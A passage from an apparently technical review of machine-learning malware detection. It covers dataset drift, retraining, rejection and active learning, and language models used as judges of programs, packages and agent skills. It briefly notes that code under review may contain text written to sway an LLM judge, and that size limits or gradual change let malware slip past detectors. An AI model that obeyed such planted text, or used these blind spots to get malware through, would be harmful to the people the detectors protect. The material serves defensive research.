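The extra generic malware would therefore lower recall by about 11 percentage points. The sandbox data also had many older families that circulated around 2013, while the endpoint data had more of the families that were spreading in 2018, such as Emotet. When the researchers resampled the sandbox malware to match the whole endpoint mix, recall fell from 93.2% to 63.2%. Every trace in this experiment still came from a sandbox, so the change of environment did not contribute to this drop.

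The benign programs in the endpoint test were also harder to classify. Microsoft was their most common publisher, which is surprising for files that an antivirus product could not clear. Almost all of Microsoft's files were updates for Windows Defender, its antivirus software. These updates make sensitive changes to a machine, and the endpoint-trained model gave them an average score about 2.5 times that of benign traces in general. The sandbox test contained only two such updates.

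Researchers often remove this difficulty by discarding files on which antivirus engines disagree. Files with 1 to 19 votes made up 27.7% of the endpoint test. Without them, the endpoint-trained model's recall would have been 67% instead of 49%.

### Programs that behave differently on every machine

Much of the remaining difference comes from the environment in which a program runs. Kaya and colleagues measured this effect by compressing pairs of behaviour traces together, which gives a distance near 0 for almost identical traces and near 1 for traces with little in common. Traces of programs from the browser maker Opera were 0.05 apart on average within one sandbox and 0.69 apart between real machines. For WannaCry, a ransomware family, the distances were 0.16 and 0.44.

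User input is one reason programs behave differently in deployment than in the sandboxes used to collect training data. The launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloads a long list of files or starts a game, depending on what the user clicks. In one of two sandboxes, it downloaded files. In the other, it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. It did not start a game in either, so a model trained on those traces had no example of what the launcher normally does.

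A sandbox also affects the data it records. The researchers found more than 100 file names that, like the Spotify one, were common in malware traces from one sandbox but absent or harmless elsewhere. They attribute these names to the sandbox's configuration and installed apps. Treating very short traces as malware also failed on real machines, where such traces were no more likely than others to be malicious.

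Kaya and colleagues tried several remedies. For endpoint training, they replaced the labels 0 and 1 with values that reflect how many antivirus engines, d, flagged a program:

label = min((d / 20)^0.75, 1)

A program with five votes gets a label of 0.35, so the model is penalized less for being unsure about it. This can limit the harm from wrong labels, such as the malware labels given to six legitimate Roblox programs in the training data. The change raised the best model's recall from 49.5% to 50.6%.

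They then trained the model to represent two traces of the same program in similar ways, so that it would rely less on details of the environment. The training procedure normally minimises the model's prediction error. They subtracted a reward for similarity:

quantity to minimise = prediction error − α × average similarity of paired traces

A larger α puts more weight on similarity. Recall rose again, to 51.8%. The combined gain of 2.3 points means about nine more programs detected, out of about 400 malicious programs in the test set.

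The best remedy for models trained in sandboxes was to resample the training malware to match the families found on real machines, which raised recall from 16.7% to 20.0%. Pairing traces from the two sandboxes raised it to 21.6%. Giving every family equal weight, a standard technique for uneven data, lowered recall slightly. Resampling to match real machines requires knowing which families are reaching users, so it can't be done with sandbox data alone.

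Adding endpoint data helped more than any of these techniques. Recall was 35% with a quarter of the training data, 41% with half and 46% with all of it. An antivirus company has far more data than the researchers had and could probably do better, although the researchers doubt it would match the sandbox results. The traces are from 2018, come from one company's customers and leave out network activity, so current products may perform differently.

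### Twelve years of Android apps

Changes over time are easier to study, because public archives record when each app appeared. Haque and colleagues trained four kinds of model on apps dated 2013 and 2014, using Drebin's features, and held back the last month of each year for testing. They also tested the models on later apps without retraining them. The next table gives the results for LightGBM, the decision-tree program.

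| Test apps | Malware missed | Benign apps wrongly flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back months of 2013 and 2014 | Under 2% | 2.7% | 97% |
| 2016–2017 | 51% | 1.9% | 59% |
| 2018–2025 | 64% | 1.3% | 47% |

The other three models missed between 64% and 70% of the malware from 2018 to 2025. No company would leave a detector unchanged for a decade, so these figures show how quickly old training examples become less useful, not how well a maintained product performs.

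F1 dropped sharply between 2016 and 2017, was higher from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018, and dropped again between 2023 and 2024. The base rate may explain part of this pattern, because a lower base rate reduces F1. Haque and colleagues wanted equal numbers of malicious and benign apps each year but could not find enough malware for 2017, 2023, 2024 or 2025. But the share of malware missed, which does not depend on the base rate, rose by more than 60 percentage points.

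The malware itself changed a great deal. Of 1,380 families in the dataset, only ten appeared in every year from 2013 to 2024. The clues that separated malware from benign apps also changed. Haque and colleagues listed the 100 most influential features for each month and compared the lists for consecutive months, using the Jaccard distance:

distance = 1 − (features on both lists / features on either list)

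The distances were close to 0.9, so only about 18 of the 100 features were on both lists. The test used only 100 apps a month, so some of the turnover may be due to chance.

One might expect a program's behaviour to age better than its code, since malware authors can rewrite a program more easily than they can change what it needs to do. Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tested this on 858,859 Android apps, each with three descriptions. The static description used Drebin-style features, the dynamic one used records of what the app did in a sandbox, and the third summarised which functions in the app call which others. They trained on 2013 apps and took their vocabulary of static features from those apps alone. These are the F1 scores for LightGBM:

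| Description of the app | 2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static features | 92% | 40% | 36% |
| Behaviour in a sandbox | 85% | 35% | 25% |
| Function calls | 92% | 33% | 30% |
| Best combination | 93% | 40% | 48% |

Behaviour did worst in the first and last periods. Combining the descriptions helped in the last period, but the table probably overstates the benefit. Kamol and colleagues report whichever combination method worked best in each period, whereas a company would have to choose one in advance. The scores also varied widely from year to year, with a standard deviation of 27 points for the combined model in the last period.

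The verdicts of models trained on the three descriptions also diverged over time. Their agreement fell from 0.77 in 2014 to below zero by 2024, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. On about 30% of the apps from 2024 and 2025, the behavioural model's verdict differed from the one the other two shared. Such disagreement could warn an analyst that a verdict is unreliable, but it does not show which model is right.

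### Whether benign apps change less than malware

Haque and colleagues suggest that the false-positive rate stayed low because benign apps behave more consistently over time. Kamol and colleagues measured the change in each class and found the opposite. They compared how often each feature value occurred in 2013 and in later years, using the Jeffreys divergence:

J = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of apps with value i in the two years. If the share of apps with a permission rises from 10% to 12%, J is about 0.004, and if it rises to 50%, J is about 0.88. The average divergence across all features was larger for benign apps than for malware, especially for function calls. Kamol and colleagues think the likely cause is changes in Android's programming interfaces and developers' habits.

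The two findings are compatible because benign apps can change a lot without receiving higher scores. An app full of new libraries may have few features that count as evidence of malware, so the model classifies it as benign. The model misses new malware for the same reason, as Tegegn and Rubin concluded about their six tools. A low false-positive rate is therefore poor evidence that the benign software has stayed the same.

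### Twelve weeks of new files, and the files every engine missed

Detectors' performance declines much less over shorter periods. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on 52 weeks of files from EMBER2024, mostly Windows programs, and tested it on the following 12 weeks. The model caught 94.5% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, with an AUC above 0.99. They concluded that their features withstand several weeks of drift.

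That average is a poor measure of how well the detector finds new malware, because most of the malware in the test set was of familiar kinds. Twelve families supplied about a third of all the malicious files in the dataset. Of the families with at least ten files in the test set, 75 were absent from the training data, but their 2,709 files made up only 0.9% of the malicious test files, so a detector that missed all of them would have lost less than one percentage point of recall.

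Joyce and colleagues therefore tested these new families separately, and did the same with the 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus engine on VirusTotal had missed at first. They combined each set with the 303,000 benign files from the ordinary test. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure much like average precision, was 0.997 in the ordinary test, 0.90 for the new families and 0.57 for the initially missed files.

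These scores also reflect a change in the base rate. Half of the files in the ordinary test were malicious, compared with 0.9% in the test on new families and 2% in the test on missed files, so random guesses would score about 0.5, 0.009 and 0.02. The AUC, which does not depend on the base rate, fell from 0.997 in the ordinary test to 0.954 for the missed files, so the missed files were clearly harder to classify. A malicious file ranked below a benign one in 4.6% of pairs instead of 0.3%.

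The missed files were also harder to detect than the new families, since they had a lower precision-recall score despite a base rate twice as high. They came from all 64 weeks, including those that supplied the training data, so they were not simply newer. Files that get past existing products may resemble benign software more closely than an ordinary new family does.

The base rate can reverse a comparison between file types. A model for 64-bit Windows programs ranked the missed programs with an AUC of 0.95, better than the 0.91 of a PDF model on the missed PDFs. But the Windows model had a lower precision-recall score, 0.47 against 0.78, because only 1.3% of its test files were malicious, compared with 12% of the PDFs.

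### Moving between collections of Windows files

A model can also fail on files from the same period if another team collected them. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) brings together several collections of Windows files that can be used to test this. They include ERMDS, which focuses on malware with disguised code; TRITIUM, with about 37,000 programs from threats found in 2022; and INFERNO, with about 1,430 malicious programs from security testers' attack exercises and custom tools for controlling infected machines.

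Disguising code may remove the clues a model relies on, so that ordinary-looking features no longer imply that a program is harmless. In threats that appear later than the training data, features can occur at different rates and indicate different things. Custom tools are unlikely to share much code with the large malware families that dominate most training data, so a detector that recognises families may do badly on these tools.

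Labelling rules also differ between collections, so a model may seem to fail on a second collection partly because it contains more borderline files. Small collections are weak evidence about false alarms. Even if a detector raised none on INFERNO's 1,432 benign files, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.2%.

### When the benign software is new

Changes in benign software can be just as damaging. In the single-author preprint *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested this by withholding one kind of benign program from training. The dataset contained 184,103 Windows files, with malware from a public collection and benign files from software built with known toolchains (the compilers and other tools that turn source code into programs).

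When the benign test files came from the same toolchains as the training files, MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes, caught 99.92% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Canale then withheld from training all the benign programs built with Microsoft's C++ compiler, including copies of Python and PowerShell, and tested the model on them. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of benign files flagged for further checks rose from 0.09% for familiar toolchains to 29.9% for the unfamiliar one.

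The model gave 18% of the unfamiliar benign files scores above 0.999, so any threshold high enough to keep the false-positive rate at 1% would have missed all the malware. Its AUC was still 0.958, which could hide this failure in a summary of results. Decision trees that used the file's structure were much less affected, keeping an AUC of 0.9996 and catching 99.2% of malware.

MalConv had probably learned to recognise the toolchain. Much Windows malware is built with Microsoft's compiler, so if the benign training files contain none of its output, traces of the compiler become good evidence that a file is malicious. They are poor evidence in deployment, because much legitimate Windows software has them too. The failure is therefore better explained by the third kind of change, in what a feature implies, than by the arrival of unfamiliar files alone. This change also explains why MalConv wrongly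 flagged unfamiliar programs, while the Android models tended to classify them as benign.

Similar shortcuts existed on other operating systems. On Linux, 61% of Canale's benign programs were built with a setting that lets the system load them at any memory address, compared with 0.85% of the malware. On macOS, a model that read file headers had an AUC of 0.999 when the malware came as "universal" files, which contain code for more than one type of processor. When the malware no longer came in that format, the AUC fell to 0.54, little better than chance.

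Withholding a whole toolchain from the training data is a severe test, especially one as common as Microsoft's, because any antivirus company would train on many programs built with it. A smaller version of the problem could still arise whenever developers adopt a new compiler or packaging tool. Canale also simulated the security systems of an organisation with 200 staff, where a static classifier used alone raised 1.6 to 5.3 false alarms a day with familiar toolchains and 57 to 539 after the toolchain changed.

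Smaller changes in the data can also raise the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. In a separate experiment, Canale trained LightGBM on three months of BODMAS, another set of Windows files, and chose a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of benign files. Over the next eleven months the AUC never fell below 0.9986, but the false-positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. If one file in 1,000 is malicious and the detector catches 99% of them, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.62% reduces precision from 50% to 14%.

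The worst month's false alarm rate of 0.62% is unlikely to be due to chance. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) reports that BODMAS has 77,142 benign files dating from 2007 to 2020, and malware from August 2019 to September 2020. Even if all the benign files fell within those 14 months, there would be about 5,500 a month. The worst month would then have had about 34 false alarms, when the threshold should have produced five or six.

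The malware changed over the same months. Malware from families absent from the training data grew from 1.3% to 18% of the monthly total. The model caught 70% to 96% of it, compared with 97% to 99% of malware from known families. At the low end of both ranges, the model would catch about 92% of all malware in a month when 18% came from new families (0.82 × 97% + 0.18 × 70%). At the same threshold, it could therefore raise more false alarms and miss more malware while its AUC stayed nearly perfect.

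## Detecting drift and retraining

Every measure of decline discussed so far depends on labels that researchers obtained afterwards, which the operator of a working detector doesn't have yet. Antivirus votes can take weeks to settle, and analysts have time to examine only a few files. The operator has to look for indirect signs that the model has become less accurate, then decide whether to adjust its scores, withhold some of its verdicts or retrain it.

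### Errors, inputs and alarms

The most direct way to check for drift is to count the classifier's errors. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers consider this more reliable than comparing newer data with older data, but that malware classifiers usually lack the labels it requires.

Random checks of passed files can easily miss a drop in recall when malware is rare. Suppose a detector scans a million files a month, 1,000 of them malicious, and its recall falls from 95% to 80%. It then misses 200 malicious files instead of 50, among about 998,000 passed files. A random audit of 1,000 passed files would find 0.2 malicious files on average, up from 0.05. Antivirus labels may not reveal the drop either, because engines overlook some newly emerging variants, as *Mitigating Emergent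 Malware Label Noise in DNN Based Android Malware Detection* (2025) points out. If the engines and the detector both miss a malicious file, the operator will count it as a correct pass.

Engineers can monitor the inputs without labels, for example by training a second classifier to tell last month's files from this month's. An AUC near 0.5 means the two months look alike, and a much higher one means something has changed. This check misses cases where a feature stays equally common but becomes a stronger or weaker sign of malware. It is also weak when malware is rare. If 0.1% of files are malicious, replacing every one of them would change the share of files with any given feature by at most 0.1 percentage points. Many of the changes it does detect are also harmless. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp,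 2026) cites a study of Android apps in which benign apps contributed very little to the loss of performance.

The alarm rate is the easiest thing to monitor, but it combines several quantities. In the next table, the detector again scans a million files, and it normally catches 95% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal month, 1,000 malicious files | 950 | 999 | 1,949 |
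| Only 500 malicious files arrive | 475 | 1,000 | 1,475 |
| Recall halves | 475 | 999 | 1,474 |
| Recall halves and the false-positive rate rises to 0.15% | 475 | 1,499 | 1,974 |

The alarm rate looks the same in a quiet month as in one when the detector misses half of what it used to catch. In the last row, the total is almost normal even though the detector misses most malware and three quarters of its alarms are false. An attacker who changes malware gradually might not trigger any of these monitors.

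### Retraining only after a drift signal

Berruz Chungata and colleagues tested three ways of using changes in the inputs to decide when to retrain:

- A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the data. A change in the ratio of items outside it to items inside it signals drift.
- A clustering method groups the items in each pair of neighbouring batches and measures how well the groups separate. Each item gets a silhouette score, s = (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance from its own cluster and b its average distance from the nearest other one. If a is 2 and b is 8, s is 0.75. A large change in the average score signals drift.
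- Maximum mean discrepancy is a statistical test of whether two batches come from the same distribution.

The researchers applied each method to four kinds of model and 20 combinations of malware families. Retraining only after a drift signal was much more accurate than never retraining. It was slightly less accurate than retraining on a schedule but required fewer models. The one-class method generally did best. In an earlier study that Kalný and colleagues summarise, the clustering method reduced the number of models trained by about 40% and kept accuracy within 0.5% of scheduled retraining. Training fewer models saves computing, but each retraining still needs labels, which usually cost more. Tests built from malware families are also weak evidence of how the methods would perform on a stream of mostly benign files.

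Kalný and colleagues looked for drift in the model itself. They trained a new decision tree on each period of EMBER2024, converted it to rules, and measured each feature's importance in those rules. For example, a rule with four conditions, one of them about entropy, adds 0.25 to the importance of entropy. They checked whether a change in these importances predicted a drop in accuracy in the next period. Only one setup, with two-month periods and importances compared by correlation, gave a positive relationship for every pair of families.

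This evidence is weak because the dataset's 64 weeks contain only about seven two-month periods, and the best of many setups may have done well partly by chance. Training a tree for each period also requires labels for that period, so the method may be more useful for explaining drift than for detecting it early.

### Correcting scores when only the base rate changes

If nothing has changed except the base rate, engineers can correct the scores without retraining. They replace the old base odds in Bayes' theorem with the new ones:

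new odds = old odds × (new base odds / old base odds)

Suppose 10% of the training items were malicious, or odds of 1 to 9, and the detector is now used where 0.2% are malicious, or 1 to 499. A score of 0.95 corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying 19 by 9/499 gives corrected odds of about 0.34 to 1, or a probability of 26%. An item would need a score of about 0.982 for its corrected probability to reach 50%.

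The correction assumes that the old scores were accurate probabilities and that P(x | y) has not changed, meaning that malicious and benign items each have the same mix of features as before. The second assumption may be false when the correction seems most necessary. If one campaign adds hundreds of malicious skills to a registry, the base rate rises, but a larger share of the malicious skills also resemble that campaign's. The operator also needs an estimate of the new base rate, which is hard to get from the share of items flagged.

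### Rejecting unfamiliar items

A detector can also decline to give a verdict on items unlike those it learned from. In malware research, the usual method comes from Transcend, a system introduced in 2017, and its successor Transcendent, published in 2022. It works as follows:

1. Engineers set aside some labelled items, called the calibration set, and do not train on them.
2. They give each calibration item a nonconformity score, which measures how unusual it is for its class.
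3. When a new item arrives, the detector predicts its class and computes its nonconformity score for that class.
4. The detector calculates a p-value, also called the item's credibility. This is the share of calibration items in the predicted class that are at least as unusual as the new item.
5. If the p-value is below the threshold for that class, the detector abstains, and the item can go to an analyst.

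Suppose the nonconformity score is 1 minus the model's probability for the class, and ten malicious calibration apps have these scores:

0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.15, 0.22, 0.31, 0.47

The model gives app A a 90% probability of being malicious, so its nonconformity score is 0.10. Five of the ten calibration apps score at least that much, so the p-value is 0.5. App B gets a 60% probability, so its score is 0.40. Only one calibration app scores at least that much, so the p-value is 0.1. With a threshold of 0.2, the detector flags A and abstains on B.

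Benign apps have their own calibration scores, which might be much lower:

0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.12

The model gives app C a 90% probability of being benign, the same confidence as for app A. But only one benign calibration app has a score of 0.10 or more, so C's p-value is 0.1 and the detector abstains. Ten calibration apps give very coarse p-values, so a real calibration set would have to be much larger.

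If new apps resemble the calibration apps, a threshold of 0.2 should reject roughly a fifth of them. A much higher rejection rate is a sign of drift and creates more work for analysts. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) explain in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* that Transcendent chooses its thresholds on labelled data to maximise F1 on the accepted items while rejecting fewer than 15%, and that under drift the actual rejection rate can exceed the planned one.

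Rejection does not help with malware that closely resembles ordinary benign software, because such malware has a high p-value for the benign class. Kaya and colleagues found that rejection helped little on real machines.

### Choosing what analysts label

Active learning updates the detector using labels from analysts. Each month the detector scores new samples, software chooses a fixed number of them for analysts to label, and engineers add the labeled samples to the training data and retrain the detector.

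The software usually chooses the items the model is least certain about, such as those with scores near 0.5. The CADE method instead chooses items far from the centre of every known class, and the HCC method compares each item with its nearest neighbours in the training data. *ALPHA* criticises the common practice of choosing items near the decision boundary, because no theory shows that this helps a model adapt to new data.

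Choosing files for retraining at random can work well. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) cite the original BODMAS study, which found that random choice did about as well as more complex methods. In their own test on BODMAS, they retrained a decision-tree model each month with a random 1% of the previous month's files, or roughly 66 files. Over a year, the share of malware it missed averaged 4.2%, compared with 6.4% without retraining.

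More labels achieved much less on Hypercube, a collection of 225,000 Android apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. Herzog and colleagues trained ten kinds of classifier on the 2021 apps, updated them monthly, and measured their performance from July 2022 to December 2024. These are the F1 scores of the best classifier at each budget:

| Labels a month | Best average F1 |
|---|---|
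| 50 | 33.1% |
| 100 | 36.0% |
| 200 | 40.2% |
| 400 | 43.5% |

Using eight times as many labels raised F1 by about ten points. Every classifier's F1 still fell at every budget, by 1.0 to 1.6 points a month at the three smaller budgets. On two older Android collections, performance hardly declined, so a labelling budget that is adequate for one stream of apps may be far too small for another.

Labelling even 400 programs a month by hand would take 4,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 25 analysts, at the estimate of ten hours per program that Raff and colleagues cited. The researchers used VirusTotal votes instead. A more complex model would not obviously reduce the number of labels needed, since *Revisiting Static Feature Based Android Malware Detection* reports that well-tuned decision trees were often more robust than neural networks once duplicate apps were removed.

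### Whether low confidence still marks the errors

Rejection and uncertainty-based active learning both rely on a model being less confident when it is wrong. Herzog and colleagues built the AURORA evaluation framework to test whether this holds under drift.

Deo, Dash and colleagues proposed using Venn-Abers predictors, which produce automatically calibrated probabilities, to identify outdated models. But calibration alone is not enough for deciding which verdicts to reject, because that depends on ranking them by how likely they are to be wrong. If a detector is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence in every verdict, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but gives no clue to which verdicts are wrong.

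AURORA therefore sorts each month's n predictions from most to least confident, calculates the share of errors among the first one, the first two and so on, and averages the results:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ (errors among the j most confident predictions / j), for j from 1 to n

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of the error rates for the most confident prediction, the two most confident, and so on up to the full set. Suppose one of four predictions is wrong. If it is the least confident, the error rates are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, and the average is 0.06. If it is the most confident, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52. The framework subtracts the best possible value for the same predictions, so a perfect ranking scores 0 and the second ranking scores 0.46. The result still depends partly on how many errors the classifier makes, so the researchers report it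 alongside F1.

They tested sixteen combinations of classifier and confidence measure on Hypercube. The classifier with the highest F1 never ranked errors best. With 400 labels a month, no combination placed more than a third of a month's errors among its 400 most uncertain apps. A random choice of 400 would have contained about 12% of the errors, so the confidence scores were informative. However, analysts who reviewed only the 400 most uncertain apps would still have missed most of the errors. CADE assumes that errors lie far from the centres of the known classes, but on Hypercube they were concentrated close to the centres.

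Rejection lowered F1 on the remaining apps for nine of the sixteen combinations. This can happen because F1 doesn't count benign apps that the detector correctly passes. Suppose a detector catches 60 malicious apps, misses 40 and raises 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 67%. If it then abstains on 25 of its correct detections and five of its false alarms, F1 on the other apps falls to 56%. Customers might be no worse off if those 30 apps stay in quarantine until an analyst reviews them. More seriously, the detector still passes all 40 malicious apps it missed.

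The workload was sometimes unpredictable too. In one test with a target of 400 rejections a month, a version of CADE averaged 706 and ranged from 33 to 2,216.

The four versions based on Transcendent did better. Rejection raised their F1 at every budget, by 0.7 to 3.7 points at the three smaller ones. However, the researchers replaced Transcendent's threshold search with one that needs no labels, so they tested its p-values rather than the full method. Rejection helped more on the three older Android collections than on Hypercube. The framework has so far covered only Android apps, so its results may not carry over to Windows programs.

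### Trident's behavioural rules

Another approach is to build a detector that needs retraining less often. Saul and colleagues' system, Trident, combines a decision-tree model of static features with rules that a large language model writes from sandbox reports.

The language model turned suspicious behaviours in reports on 4,307 malicious Windows programs, all from the first month of BODMAS, into 13,998 rules. Any rule that flagged one or more of 7,006 benign programs was then discarded. This check matters because the language model wrongly flagged 8.8% of benign programs when it judged reports directly. For example, it labelled changes to a computer's internet proxy settings as suspicious, but a rule for that behaviour flagged 158 of the benign programs.

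After the checks, 8,648 rules remained, grouped into clusters of similar rules. A program that matches rules from more than six clusters counts as malicious, one that matches none counts as benign, and anything in between is uncertain. Trident takes a majority vote of the static model, the rules and the language model's reading of the report. The next table gives average results over the following twelve months.

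| Detector | New labels | Malware caught | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static model | None | 93.6% | 0.10% | 96.6% |
| Static model, retrained monthly | 1% of files | 95.8% | 0.08% | 97.8% |
| Rules, with the language model for uncertain cases | None | 93.6% | 0.24% | 96.6% |
| Trident | None | 96.4% | 0.03% | 98.2% |

Over twelve months, the static model and the rules caught the same share of malware on average. The static model missed under 5% of malware from families in its training data in the first nine months and 11% to 15% in the last three, while the rules missed 3% to 7% throughout. The rules did better on new families in eleven of the twelve months, since new malware often shares some behaviours with old malware. The rules failed mostly on programs that crashed or did little in the sandbox, which the static model could still classify.

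Kamol and colleagues had found that descriptions of behaviour aged no better than static ones. The results may differ because of how Trident represents behaviour. Saul and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same sandbox reports, and these performed worse in the later months, while the rules did not. A language model may be better at ignoring accidental details, such as the Spotify file name that was common only in sandboxed malware.

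However, the BODMAS files date from 2019 and 2020, years before the language model's training data ends, so that data may have included information about some of the malware. To check, the researchers wrote new rules from malware first seen in 2026 and tested them on 589 other samples from that year. The rules caught 93.9%, close to the 94.2% that rules alone had caught on BODMAS. This makes memorisation a less likely explanation for the BODMAS result. But the check did not measure drift, because the rules and the test samples came from the same year, or current false alarms, because it included no new benign programs. Trident's false-positive rate of 0.03% is also based on only about ten false positives. Every program also needs a sandbox report, which can take five minutes or more to produce.

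### Retraining on the detector's own verdicts

The easiest labels to obtain are the detector's own verdicts, which researchers call pseudo-labels when they use them for training. Berruz Chungata and colleagues mention one such method, MORPH, for adapting neural networks to drift. A model trained on its own verdicts can learn its mistakes as if they were correct.

Suppose 1,000 apps from a new malware family arrive, and the detector flags 200 and passes 800. If engineers retrain the detector on its own verdicts, four in five of the family's apps will be labelled benign. Features that only this family has will then count as evidence that an app is harmless, and the new model will probably flag fewer of its apps the next month. An error monitor that used the same labels would show no problem, because the new model's outputs would match those labels more closely than before.

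The same process can also stop the detector from abstaining. In the ten-sample example, app C had a benign p-value of 0.1, so the detector abstained. If five missed apps from C's family entered the benign calibration set, each with a nonconformity score of at least 0.10, then six of the 15 calibration apps would be at least as unusual as C. C's p-value would rise to 0.4, and the detector would pass it.

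Training only on confident verdicts helps only if those verdicts are right, and in Herzog and colleagues' tests most errors lay outside the most uncertain group. Analysts who label only uncertain items would never see a family that the detector confidently passes. Labelling some randomly chosen items as well gives them a chance to find it, although a small one if the family is rare. Re-scanning old files also helps, because later antivirus votes can correct some wrong labels. Engineers should also keep pseudo-labelled items out of the calibration set and any test used to decide whether the retrained model replaces the old one.

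## Language models as judges of programs, packages and agent skills

A classifier trained on labelled files needs new labels as malware changes, and those labels are slow or expensive to get. A large language model can assess code without this training. Engineers who use one as an "LLM judge" give it the code, ask in ordinary language whether the code is malicious, and act on the answer.

### From code to verdict

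Most LLM judges work in roughly this way:

1. Software selects what the model will read. This may be a whole program, the main files of a package, or only the lines that changed between two versions.
2. The software adds a prompt that describes what to look for and how to answer.
3. In some systems the model can also call tools, such as a file search or a decompiler (which turns a compiled program back into something like source code), and read the results.
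4. The model returns a verdict, or a list of findings with a severity for each.
5. A second check, often by the same model, may discard findings that lack support.
6. A fixed rule turns what is left into a decision.

AI-Infra-Guard, Tencent's scanner for agent skills, starts each skill at 100 points and subtracts points for each finding. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) counted a score of 60 or less as a decision to block. One serious finding or two moderate ones can lower a skill's score that far.

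A language model's main advantage over fixed features is that it can compare what code does with its stated purpose. For example, skill-vetter, an open-source judge, is prompted to check whether each permission fits the skill's stated purpose. Reading saved passwords makes sense for a password importer but not for a weather forecast tool. A weighted sum of features can't easily make that comparison because the features seldom record the program's stated purpose, which may in any case be false.

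Length is one limit, because a model can read only so much text at once and some packages are enormous. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, looked at 9,127 benign packages with a median length of 288 lines of code and a mean of 134,148. Cisco's scanner for agent skills leaves out whatever exceeds its limits, which could include an attacker's code.

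Language-model judges can also be expensive and slow. Yang and colleagues found that skill-vetter cost about a tenth of a cent per skill with Qwen3.6, a small open model, and 51 cents with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Running it on all 85,130 skills they downloaded from the ClawHub registry would cost about $100 with Qwen3.6 or about $43,000 with GPT-5.4. Judges took between 20 seconds and four and a half minutes per skill, while most scanners with fixed rules took four seconds or less.

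Verdicts can also vary with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. With one style of prompt, a coding model tested by Ryan and colleagues had an F1 of 0 at the lowest temperature and 1 at the highest. The item under examination may also contain text written to sway the model.

Many language-model judges answer only yes or no, so operators have no score on which to set a threshold. To reduce false alarms, they have to reword the prompt, ignore findings below some severity, or switch models, all of which give less precise control than a numerical score.

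### Project Ire on drivers and on unresolved files

Compiled programs are harder to judge than scripts because the source code is missing. Project Ire, a prototype Microsoft announced on 5 August 2025, reverse-engineers them. Automated tools first identify the file's type and structure, then reconstruct its control-flow graph, a map of the order in which parts of the program can run. A language model then works through the program's functions, calling decompilers and other tools, and summarises what each function does. Every result goes into a "chain of evidence" that an analyst can check later. The system can also run a validator, which compares the claims in its report with that record and draws on statements from Microsoft's reverse engineers.

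The validator checks the model's claims because the model can misread code. In one program that shuts down antivirus software, the model described a function as a defence against debugging, and the validator marked that claim as unsupported. The verdict was still correct because the program did contain functions that closed antivirus programs.

Microsoft tested Project Ire on two sets of files:

| Test files | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
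|---|---|---|---|
| Public Windows drivers | 98% | 83% | 2% |
| Nearly 4,000 files that no automated tool had settled | 89% | 26% | 4% |

Drivers are programs that let Windows control hardware. The two classes came from different sources: the malicious drivers from a public database of drivers that attackers have used, and the benign ones from Windows Update. The model's training data may also have included information about some of the malicious drivers. The second test was much harder. Its files were newer than the model's training data, and all of them were waiting for a human expert because Microsoft's other tools had failed to classify them.

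Microsoft does not give the share of malicious files in either set, but it can be estimated from the published figures with the odds form of Bayes' theorem. In the second test, a precision of 89% means the odds that a flagged file was malicious were about 8 to 1. The likelihood ratio, which is the detection rate divided by the false positive rate, is 26% / 4%, or 6.5. Dividing the odds by this ratio gives prior odds of about 1.24 to 1, so roughly 55% of the files were malicious. The same calculation gives about 54% for the drivers. Both estimates are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

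If 2,200 of 4,000 files were malicious, Project Ire would have flagged about 572 of them, plus 72 benign files. It would have passed about 3,356 files, of which 1,628 were malicious. An alarm is therefore strong enough to act on in this queue, but a "benign" verdict only lowers the chance that a file is malicious from 55% to about 49%, so it could not replace the expert's review. The 89% precision depends on the queue's high share of malicious files. With the same error rates, precision would be about 6% if 1% of the files were malicious.

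### Thirteen models on Python packages

Packages for scripting languages usually come as source code, which a language model can read directly. Ryan and colleagues gave Python files to 13 models, using five prompt styles and up to three temperatures. Average F1 ranged from 0.40 for a small version of Google's Gemma to 0.99 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025), the only proprietary model in the study.

Most of the errors were false alarms. Precision was below 50% in 51% of the configurations, and recall in only 1.6%. The prompt mattered far more than the temperature. A plain request for a verdict gave an average F1 of 0.74. Adding a few worked examples, which often helps language models, reduced it to 0.23, not far above the score of about 0.18 that a model would get by flagging every file in the test.

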